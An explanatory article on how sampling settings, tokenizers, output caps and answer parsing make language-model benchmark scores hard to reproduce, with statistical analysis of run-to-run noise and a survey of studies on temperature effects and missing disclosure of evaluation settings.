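# Why language-model evaluations are hard to reproduce: unrecorded sampling settings and token counts that depend on the tokenizer

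## What happens between a benchmark question and a published score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the replies. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside groups run the same tests to check them. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers, so a score is an estimate that depends on the settings the tester chose for this random selection. Anyone repeating the measurement needs to know those settings, but published results often omit some of them.

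One problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is about a book that costs 19.50 dollars after a 25 percent discount. The model has to find the original price. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) gave thirteen models GSM8K problems and documented each step from question to score in unusual detail.

An evaluation harness, the software that sends the questions and marks the replies, first puts each question into a template with instructions. These templates vary between harnesses, even for simple tests. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that runs benchmarks, compared four popular harnesses on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and found a different template in each. A second template, specific to the model, adds markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.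 The one for Llama models also adds the current date, so La Rosa's prompts differed slightly between runs on different days.

Next, the tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page puts a token at about four characters, though the figure varies because each model family has its own tokenizer. From these tokens the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, meaning every possible next piece of text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. For a token with score $s_i$ and a temperature $T$,

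$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| B | 1 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| C | 0 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The model and its scores are the same in every column, so temperature alone changes the chance of drawing C from about one in five to one in sixty. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score (here A).

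The inference engine, the software that runs the model, draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and has the model score the whole vocabulary again. In La Rosa's runs at temperature 0.7, the median GSM8K reply took 212 such steps. If the most probable token had a 99 percent chance at every step, a reply of that length would consist entirely of most-probable tokens only 12 percent of the time. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, a single different token early on can change the rest of the solution.

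### The settings that control the draw

Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but leaves every token possible. Three other settings remove unlikely tokens, and the engine then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1 in the example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps A and B (together 0.910) and drops C. Holtzman and colleagues objected to top-k's fixed number because the number of reasonable continuations varies with context, from only one to dozens. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines min-p, which has a similar motive, as keeping every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the highest one. A min-p of 0.1 keeps all three tokens at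 temperature 1, where the cut-off is 0.067, but drops C at temperature 0.5, where the cut-off rises to 0.087.

The result also depends on whether the engine applies temperature or top-p first. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, if the engine applies temperature first, A alone reaches 0.867, so A is the only token left and the draw is no longer random. If it applies top-p first, to the probabilities at temperature 1, both A and B survive, and B then has a 12 percent chance. A record of "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.8" doesn't specify the order, which differs between setups. La Rosa notes that the inference engine llama.cpp truncates first by default, while La Rosa's own main runs applied temperature first.

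A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. *CTRL* (2019), which introduced it, divides such a token's score by about 1.2. Dividing a negative score would raise it, so common implementations multiply negative scores instead, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Adding 10 to all three scores in the table changes none of the probabilities, since only the differences between scores count. But a penalty of 1.2 on token A cuts its probability from 0.665 to 0.587 when the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and to 0.212 when they are 12, 11 and 10. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) studies this effect and replicates it in llama.cpp and vLLM, another widely used engine. Penalties that subtract a fixed amount do not have this effect. Implementations can also differ in which tokens they penalise.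 *CTRL* penalises tokens the model has generated, whereas vLLM also penalises tokens from the prompt, according to its *sampling_params* documentation.

The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. With the same seed, the same software and the same probabilities, the generator makes the same draws.

Generation ends when the model produces an end-of-text token, writes a stop string listed by the tester, or reaches the output cap, which is the largest number of tokens it may generate. La Rosa set the cap at 512 tokens for GSM8K and 1,024 for MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Even at the ordinary temperature of 0.7, the model OLMo-3 reached the cap on 47 percent of its MMLU-Pro replies.

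Some providers also offer an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before and while it answers. Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five levels, from low to max, and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The output cap is still a hard limit, and it covers reasoning that the user never sees. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide warns that a model can use its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and return no visible answer, so it suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens when first trying these models.

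### From a reply to a percentage

The harness must now extract an answer from a few hundred tokens of text. La Rosa's prompt included an instruction to end with a sentence of the form "The final answer is 26". If the parser found that sentence, it used the number there. Otherwise, it fell back on the last number in the reply (for multiple choice, the last letter in parentheses), and if there was none, it marked the reply wrong. Mistral-7B left out the requested sentence in 26 to 32 percent of its GSM8K replies, so the parser often had to use the fallback.

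Other evaluators treat unreadable replies differently. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias in language models, leaves them out of its calculations. This choice can change an accuracy score considerably. If a model gives 60 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 15 that the parser cannot read, its accuracy is 60 percent when the unreadable replies count as wrong and 71 percent when they are left out. Some benchmarks don't parse replies for an answer. Coding tests usually run the model's program against a set of checks, and a few benchmarks use a second language model to mark the replies, so the choice of that model also affects the score.

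The headline number is often pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt. It belongs to a family of measures that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used for programming problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

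$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, so a model that solves the book problem in 48 of 64 attempts earns 0.75 of a point for it. A pass@1 score can therefore average many attempts per problem, and readers can't tell from the name how many the evaluators ran.

### Three meanings of "reproduce"

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) separates the outcome of an experiment from the analysis of that outcome and from the conclusion that researchers draw. In a language-model benchmark, the outcome is the text of the replies, the analysis gives the score, and the conclusion is the verdict on which model is better. A repeat can match the original at any of these levels, and each level requires different information.

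Getting exactly the same text is the hardest kind of reproduction. It requires the exact model version, the full prompt including the date in its header, the tokenizer, every decoding setting, the seed, and the software and hardware versions. It also requires the original replies for comparison. This is impossible with many commercial models because users can't control all the settings. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) covers a catalogue of 205 models, of which 33 give the user no control over temperature and another 25 accept no seed. Even a full record may not be enough, because a model's output can still vary slightly between runs at temperature 0.

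Reproducing a score to within sampling error does not require a seed. The evaluator needs the same model, prompt, decoding settings, output cap and marking rule, because together they fix the probability of a correct answer to each question. The evaluator can then use the number of attempts per question to estimate how closely two runs should agree. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that scores for the same model differed by more than 3 points between runs with 16 or fewer attempts per question, while runs with 64 attempts matched other developers' published scores to within about 1 point. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) leaves seeds unfixed and reports statistics over many runs, on the grounds that most providers offer no seed and that users encounter this variation anyway.

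A repeated evaluation can reach the same conclusion about which model is better even when the scores change. *PRIMAD-LID* (2026), a framework for computational reproducibility, requires a repeat to be consistent with the original findings, not bit-for-bit identical. But judging which model is better requires both models' scores and settings, as well as the number of questions. Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74 to 80 percent, a spread that was not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a score near 77 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4 points. A 6-point lead on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Results for each question would help, because comparing the two models question by question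 usually reduces the error.

Evaluators often use different settings for different models, so the results of a comparison depend on the settings chosen for each. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) uses temperature 0.6 for most models but 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3-0324, following the provider's advice. This is reasonable, and it means the report compares models as their makers recommend running them. A ranking that holds when the temperature changes would be stronger evidence than one that repeats only under the original settings. Gundersen makes the general point that the more varied the conditions under which a conclusion holds, the surer one can be of it.

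### What "1,200 tokens" leaves open

The settings and the tokenizer can be recorded briefly. *SyntaxBench* (2026) lists its settings in five lines: temperature 0, top-p 1, an output cap of 2,048 tokens (8,192 for models in thinking mode), no repetition penalty and no stop strings. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) states in one clause that it uses each model's native tokenizer, the one that encodes the model's input and decodes its output.

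A published figure such as "average answer length: 1,200 tokens", with neither record attached, might describe a model that gave half its answers in 800 tokens and half in 1,600. An output cap of 1,024 tokens would cut off the longer answers and lower the average to 912. The effort setting can also change the figure, as can the decision to count hidden reasoning. OpenAI's guide shows a reply of 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the user received at most 162 tokens of text.

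The same answers can have different token counts under different tokenizers. Chen and colleagues adapted the GPT-3 tokenizer to program code by adding tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30 percent. Answers in code that averaged 1,200 tokens under the old tokenizer would average about 840 under the new one.

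## How much does a score depend on the decoding settings?

A model that picks its tokens at random has some chance of answering each benchmark question correctly, and that chance changes with the decoding settings. Let $\theta$ stand for all the settings together (temperature, top-p, output cap and the rest), and let $p_i(\theta)$ be the chance of a correct answer to question $i$ under them, with the same model, prompt and marking rule throughout. For a benchmark of $n$ questions, the quantity behind the score is the average of these chances:

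$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(\theta)$$

Testers estimate $S(\theta)$ by running the model through the questions once or several times and counting the correct answers, so every published score depends partly on chance. More runs reduce this random error, but they can't make up for a missing setting, because without $\theta$ there is no single score for the runs to approach.

Suppose that, at temperature 0.6, a model always solves ten questions of a 30-question test, solves another ten half of the time and never solves the last ten. Its $S$ is 50 percent. If at temperature 1 it solves the middle ten only 30 percent of the time and does the same on the rest, its $S$ is 43.3 percent. One team runs the test many times at 0.6 and publishes 50 percent, another runs it many times at 1 and publishes 43 percent, and both are right. A reader who sees only the second score can't tell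 whether the model is weaker than the first team thought or the second team used a different temperature. A thousand more runs by the second team would make its estimate more precise but wouldn't explain the difference.

### The noise in a finite number of runs

A single attempt at question $i$ is like a coin toss that comes up correct with chance $p_i$, and its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the attempts are independent, their variances add, so the number of correct answers in $K$ runs has variance $K\sum p_i(1-p_i)$. The score is that number divided by $nK$, and dividing a quantity by $nK$ divides its variance by $n^2K^2$. This leaves

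$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}{n^2 K}$$

In the example at temperature 0.6, the questions that the model always or never solves add nothing to the variance, and each of the middle ten adds 0.25, for a total of 2.5. Dividing by 900 gives 0.0028, whose square root is 0.053, so one run has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Averaging several runs divides this by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 1.7 points for 10 runs, 1.3 for 16 and 0.7 for 64. The real difference of 6.7 points would be about the size of the noise in the comparison (7 points) with one run at each temperature, but unmistakable with 64.

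The product $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of one run can't exceed $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. That limit is 9.1 percentage points for 30 questions, 7.9 for 40 and 2.2 for 500.

The analysis so far covers only these 30 questions. How well the model solves problems of this kind in general is more uncertain, because another 30 questions would contain a different mix of easy and hard ones. In the example, this adds 7.5 points of standard error, which more runs on the same questions would not reduce.

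### Reasoning models on short mathematics exams

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured both the noise in scores and the effect of the decoding settings in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (COLM 2025). They tested nine open models of about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The tests were AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have 30 and 40 competition problems, and MATH500, which has 500 problems.

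Hochlehnert and colleagues began with 20 runs per model that differed only in the random seed, at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9. They write that the standard deviation across seeds was 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure can't be right for independent sampling, because the true standard deviation on a 30-question test is at most 9.1 points. Chance could push a standard deviation measured over 20 runs slightly above that limit, but not to 15. In their final results, the standard deviations on AIME'24 range from 0 to 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 7, close to the 5.3 in the worked example. The 15 may be the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15. Either way, a single run on such a test is poor evidence, and they recommend at least ten.

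They then raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, holding top-p at 0.9 and averaging over seeds. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points across the temperatures. Moving top-p from 0 to 1 at temperature 0.8 changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Some of this variation is still noise. If temperature had no effect, eleven averages of ten runs each would span about 5 points in the worked example, and the widest of nine such spans would be around 7. So luck can explain a good part of the largest shift on a 30-question exam, but hardly all of it.

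Perhaps surprisingly, higher temperatures within this range gave better peak accuracy on all three tests, along with more spread between runs. One possible reason is repetition at lower temperatures. Holtzman and colleagues found that text built from only the most probable tokens tends to fall into loops, and a model that loops in the middle of a long solution never reaches its answer.

Developers of such models had been using quite different settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed what 21 models' papers and web pages gave for AIME'24. A selection:

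| Models | Temperature | Top-p | Length limit (tokens) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, four sizes | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| OpenThinker-32B, Bespoke-Stratos | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| Oat-Zero, two sizes | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |
| MiniMath-R1-1.5B | not given | not given | not given | not given |

The length limits in this table differ by a factor of eleven. An output cap changes $p_i$ from the chance of a correct answer to the chance of a correct answer that also fits under the cap. When Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered the cap for three of the models, accuracy fell on every test. The loss is smaller than the share of replies cut short because long replies are less likely to be right even without a cap. Even among replies that ended well before the limit, those above 10,000 tokens were wrong more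 often than short ones.

### How much of the reported progress survived

The developers of many of these models claimed that a new training method had improved on a starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models with one harness, one type of rented machine, ten seeds on the small tests and the best sampling settings they found for each method. The starting model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7 percent on AIME'24. Three Open-RS models, trained further with reinforcement learning (which rewards correct answers), scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7. Their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0.

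The paper's opening figure shows that the improvements fall within the spread of the starting model's individual runs, which the paper takes as a sign that they are not significant. That test is too strict for averages of ten runs, which vary about a third as much as single runs. By the paper's standard deviations, DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is about three standard errors, and even STILL-3, which the paper counts among the failures, leads by 6.0 points, or 2.6 standard errors. Results on the following year's exam, AIME'25, are stronger evidence, because STILL-3's lead shrank to 1.7 points while DeepScaleR's was still 8.0. The Open-RS gains fail by either standard.

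The rerun showed that some published gains disappeared under different test conditions. But it changed the software, hardware, prompts and decoding settings together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the decoding settings.

### When a higher temperature ruins the answer

La Rosa isolated temperature more cleanly by keeping everything else the same for thirteen models, and went above 1. Each model answered 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro three times at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with no top-p or other truncation. Six models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro from the lowest temperature to the highest. The other seven lost 10 at most. These are the MMLU-Pro accuracies, in percent, of the six and of three steadier models:

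| Model | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0 | 42.7 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Each score is based on 150 replies and has a standard deviation of up to 4 points, so differences in the middle column may be due to chance. Hermes-3 scored 10.7 points lower at 1.0 than at 0.7, but when La Rosa repeated both runs, it scored 42.7 each time. The drops at 1.3 are too large to be explained by chance. The largest, for Llama-3.2-3B, also recurred when La Rosa used a second inference engine with full-precision weights.

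In all six models, the share of replies that hit the output cap or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that stated a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. A typical failed reply opens with a sensible plan, drifts, and then turns into strings of unrelated words until it reaches the cap. Some replies at temperature 0.7 also hit the cap, but in a blind check of Llama-3.1-8B's capped replies, all eight from 0.7 were coherent reasoning that was cut off before it finished, while all eight from 1.3 were gibberish.

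A calculation shows how a modest change in temperature can do this. Suppose that at every step the model chooses between one sensible token and 100 stray tokens, each scoring 12 lower. By the temperature formula, each stray token is $e^{-12/T}$ times as probable as the sensible one. If the chance of drawing a stray token at each step is $\varepsilon$, the chance of drawing none in $L$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. The two values of $L$ below are the median reply lengths in La Rosa's runs at temperature 0.7, which were 212 tokens for GSM8K and 398 for MMLU-Pro.

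| | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a stray token at one step | 0.0004% | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| Chance of none in 212 tokens | 99.9% | 88% | 13% |
| Chance of none in 398 tokens | 99.9% | 78% | 2% |

With all of these settings, the model still picks a sensible token at least 99 percent of the time at each step, but over a whole reply the differences between settings can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure. Real models are less sensitive than this, since they can often recover from one odd word, and the gap between sensible and stray tokens varies from step to step. But the calculation fits the data, in which accuracy drops steeply rather than gradually and falls first on the test with longer replies. On GSM8K, only two of the thirteen models lost more than 12 points.

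It also explains why truncation helps. In the example at temperature 1.3, the sensible token holds 99 percent of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 would remove every stray token. La Rosa tried truncation on four collapsing models, and the best method brought accuracy at 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Truncation produced no measurable gain for six steadier models at 0.7 and 1.0.

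The order in which the engine applies temperature and top-p can also change the score. On MMLU-Pro at temperature 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7 percent with no truncation, 16 percent when the engine applied temperature and then top-p 0.95, and 37.5 percent when it applied top-p first. These figures are averages over several levels of weight compression. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points in the seven models of La Rosa's main comparison.

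A model that loses little at temperature 1.3 can lose much more at higher temperatures. Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points on GSM8K at 1.3, 24 at 1.5 and 70 at 1.7. The temperature at which the drop begins differs between models, and training affects it. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in the later training that turned it into an assistant, yet Hermes-3 lost half as much.

These results are limited to small models, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, run with their reasoning modes off. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were the first in the file and all concern business, although a second set drawn from all 14 subjects gave the same pattern in the three models that La Rosa retested. Few evaluators use a temperature of 1.3, so the large losses matter mainly as a warning about what an unrecorded temperature could conceal and as the clearest illustration of the mechanism.

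### Variation that temperature 0 does not remove

Since randomness causes the noise, an obvious remedy is to request temperature 0. *ReasonBENCH* tested this as part of a larger study of repeated runs, covering twelve models and ten reasoning strategies (procedures built around a model, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote). It compared the strategies on a single model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and compared the models with no added strategy, running each configuration 30 times. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77 percent of paired runs. The best model outscored its nearest rival in 88 percent.

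Averaging several runs of each strategy fixes most of this. If run scores follow a bell curve, a 77 percent win rate means the gap between the two strategies' averages is about three quarters of the standard deviation of the difference between one run of each. Averaging five runs of each would raise the chance of ranking them correctly to about 95 percent.

*ReasonBENCH* compared temperatures 0, 0.35 and 0.7 and found about as much spread between runs at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. The paper concludes that token sampling is not the main source of this variation. That is a little too strong, because requesting temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text, and a strategy that passes one reply into the next call can turn a small difference into a large one. The result does rule out the common assumption that a run at temperature 0 needs no repeats.

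Safety tests show the same effect on individual questions. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the five replies at a single temperature did not all get the same label.

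| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Some of the changes in the first row come from inconsistent labelling. Larsen traced at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0 to the judge alone.

These percentages measure how often replies to the same request get different labels, not how much a score changes, and they look more alarming than a score would. A model that complies with a request 10 percent of the time will give mixed labels in 41 percent of sets of five replies and in 88 percent of sets of twenty. So the rate depends on how many replies the tester collects, and it can be high while the average refusal rate hardly moves. But a safety tester may be looking for exactly that rare compliance,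 and one reply per request can miss it. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single reply matched the label that Larsen derived from all the samples 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Most requests for copyrighted text gave unstable results, while almost no requests about self-harm did.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Three benchmarks from 2026 included temperature checks and found that it barely mattered.

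Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison in *STEPBENCH*, which uses 6,885 procedures from the website wikiHow to test whether models understand everyday instructions. They ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash at temperatures 0 and 1. Accuracy in choosing a procedure's last step was 78.8 percent at temperature 0 and 77.4 percent at temperature 1. Accuracy in putting shuffled steps back in order was 58.7 and 59.4 percent. The share of complete plans that another model judged free of critical errors was 84.5 and 83.0 percent. The largest difference was 3.2 points in favour of temperature 1, on a measure of partial credit for the ordering task. With so many questions, one run has a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points, so noise could not have hidden a large effect. For this one model and these tasks, temperature had only a small effect, and neither setting scored consistently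 higher.

Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared temperatures 0, 0.3 and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on *QuantEval*, a benchmark of financial knowledge, calculation and trading code. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the knowledge questions and 0.8 on the calculations. The share of trading programs that ran without failing changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, or one program in 60.

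The absence of a large effect is believable, but these figures aren't reliable enough to measure a small one. In three repeat runs at temperature 0.7, the knowledge scores of all three models fell by about half a point in the second run and rose by about 0.9 in the third. Scores from independent runs of three unrelated models would rarely move together like this. The coding scores at temperature 0 also differ slightly from the main results, although Kang and colleagues give the same temperature for both.

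The third check, from *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), compared model rankings across temperature settings. It asked eleven models to choose between two defensible courses of action in 225 short scenarios about cultural values, once at temperature 0 and again at the temperature their developers recommend. There are no right answers, and a model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side. The two rankings agreed better than chance. This is a modest standard, as Didenko and colleagues acknowledge, because several models in the middle can trade places even when two rankings agree much better than chance.

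### What separates the large effects from the small ones

| Work | Temperatures | Questions per test | What the model writes | Effect of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 30 to 500 | Reasoning of up to 32,768 tokens | Up to 15 points |
| La Rosa | 0.7 to 1.3 | 50 | A few hundred tokens | Up to 38 points |
| Kang and colleagues | 0 to 0.7 | 60 to 855 | Short reasoning or a program | Up to 1.7 points |
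| Rahmani and colleagues | 0 and 1 | 6,885 | A choice, an ordering or a short plan | Up to 3.2 points |
| Didenko and colleagues | 0 and recommended | 225 | A choice between two options | Ranking largely kept |

The effect of output length is the easiest to explain. A model that only has to name one of two options makes few random draws. In Didenko and colleagues' runs at temperature 0, the typical model repeated its own choice about 99.5 percent of the time. When a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, each token is another chance for the reasoning to change, though many different lines of reasoning lead to the same answer.

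The range of temperatures tested matters because accuracy does not change linearly with temperature. The three benchmarks with small effects report no tests above temperature 1, except possibly where *GYROval* used developers' recommended settings, and the heavy losses in La Rosa's data all came at 1.3 or higher. Below 1, raising the temperature improved the peak accuracy of the long-reasoning models, had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash and probably hurt Llama-3.1-8B. A rule of thumb such as "lower is more accurate" would therefore give the wrong correction for some models.

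The effect of decoding settings also varies by model, and these comparisons don't show why. The commercial models' scores held steady, and the models with large losses were small and open. But the commercial models were tested at lower temperatures and mostly on shorter tasks, which may explain their steadiness. Size alone doesn't reliably predict the loss. In La Rosa's runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 was among the steadiest models, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was among the six that collapsed.

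Adding questions of the same kind to a benchmark reduces the noise in its scores, so a reader can see whether temperature had an effect, but it doesn't make a model's chance of answering correctly less sensitive to temperature. A 5-point difference between two single runs on AIME'24 means almost nothing, while the same difference on 6,885 questions would be far outside the noise.

An unknown temperature between 0 and 1 probably leaves a strong commercial model's score uncertain by a point or two on a large benchmark with short answers. For a small reasoning model on a 30-question exam, the uncertainty could be 10 points or more, and a low output cap could add to it. Few studies cover the cases between these two, particularly large current models that write very long answers.

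### One setting for every model, or each developer's own?

Evaluators who record everything still have to choose $\theta$. Some apply one setting to all models. Kang and colleagues ran their main comparison at temperature 0 with top-p 0.95. They argued that, because temperature hardly changed the scores, the ranking reflects differences in capability and not in sampling. *ReasonBENCH* also used the same settings across models wherever the providers allowed it. With a shared setting, nobody can choose a favourable one for each model, and the conditions can be reported in one line. Differences between scores also can't come from differences in the temperatures the evaluator requested.

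Hochlehnert and colleagues instead recommend that evaluators use the best settings for each model. They argue that a common setting may suit one model and handicap another, so the comparison partly measures which model suits the evaluator's choice. In La Rosa's MMLU-Pro results, for example, Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B tie at 48.0 percent when both run at a temperature of 0.7. The smaller model leads by 9 points when both run at 1.0, and by 37 at 1.3.

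Using the same temperature for every model isn't neutral, because models' scores can differ in scale. The temperature formula divides every token's score by $T$, so if one model's scores are all twice as large as another's, it behaves at temperature 1 exactly as the other does at 0.5. Training determines how widely a model's scores are spread, so the same temperature can mean nearly greedy decoding for one model and fairly loose sampling for another.

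Temperature 0 avoids this difficulty, because doubling the scores doesn't change which token ranks first. But Didenko and colleagues describe a drawback, using an argument from Miller. If a model's chances of success at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the possible questions, their variance is 1/12. Greedy decoding turns each chance into a success or a failure, which raises the variance to 1/4. A score at temperature 0 therefore depends more on which questions are in the benchmark, and repeating the run doesn't reduce this dependence. Greedy decoding can also change the average. In the 30-question example, the ten questions that the model solves half of the time would each become always right or always wrong, so the score could land anywhere from 33 to 67 percent. Most people also don't use these models at temperature 0.

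The case for individual settings also has a weakness, because choosing the best settings for each model can inflate its score. If an evaluator tries eleven temperatures on a benchmark and reports the highest score, that score will on average exceed the true value even if temperature has no effect. With the noise in the worked example, the expected excess is about 8 points if each temperature is run once and 2.6 points if each score is an average of ten runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise evaluators to tune each model once and then keep its settings the same across tasks, which reduces this bias. Tuning on separate questions would remove it. Using the developer's published recommendation also takes the choice away from the evaluator, but gives it to a party with an interest in the result.

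Testing every model at a common setting shows how they compare under one sampling rule, which suits research on sampling itself. Testing each model at its recommended settings shows what a user who follows the instructions can expect, which is usually what a buyer or a regulator wants to know. For most leaderboards, recommended values fixed in advance seem the better choice, provided the evaluator publishes them for every model. If the budget allows, an evaluator can run both, as Didenko and colleagues did. If the two rankings agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of convention, but if they disagree, as they could for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, a claim that one model is better has to include the settings.

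## Which settings do published results leave out, and what value then applies?

Most published scores come without a temperature or an output cap. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked a database of 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, for a few settings needed to repeat the tests. Among the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the database, temperature was missing from 93.9 percent and the output cap from 95.6 percent. For benchmarks of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, they also looked for the evaluation's plan and its limits, and found neither in any record.

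These figures cover only what the database records. Much of the database comes from leaderboards and harness output, so a temperature stated only in a paper's appendix can count as missing. Papers on reasoning models often state the temperature, as did five of the six entries selected above from Hochlehnert and colleagues' table. Some models also have no temperature setting to report. But the check did not require a seed, top-p or hardware, so even a record that passed could omit much of the setup.

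Developers' own reports left more of the basic fields blank than independent ones did. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the database held one result from the developer and one from an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' records had 16.6 percent of the basic fields filled in on average, and the developers' had none. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Missing settings could hide the reason for some of these gaps. Others could be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for.

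A database can't show whether a paper explains its settings in the text. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked by reading the papers. They began after finding two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but still couldn't tell which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds (the software that gives an agent its tools and runs it step by step), and the official scaffold had changed version in the meantime.

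Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question sets. They scored each paper on five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Two papers scored 1 on the settings used to run the model, nine scored 0.5, and one, for the assistant benchmark GAIA, scored 0. Most gave a temperature or mentioned greedy decoding, but few gave the inference engine, the seed, the output cap per task or the date of the run. The date matters because a provider can change the model behind a name such as "gpt-4o" without notice.

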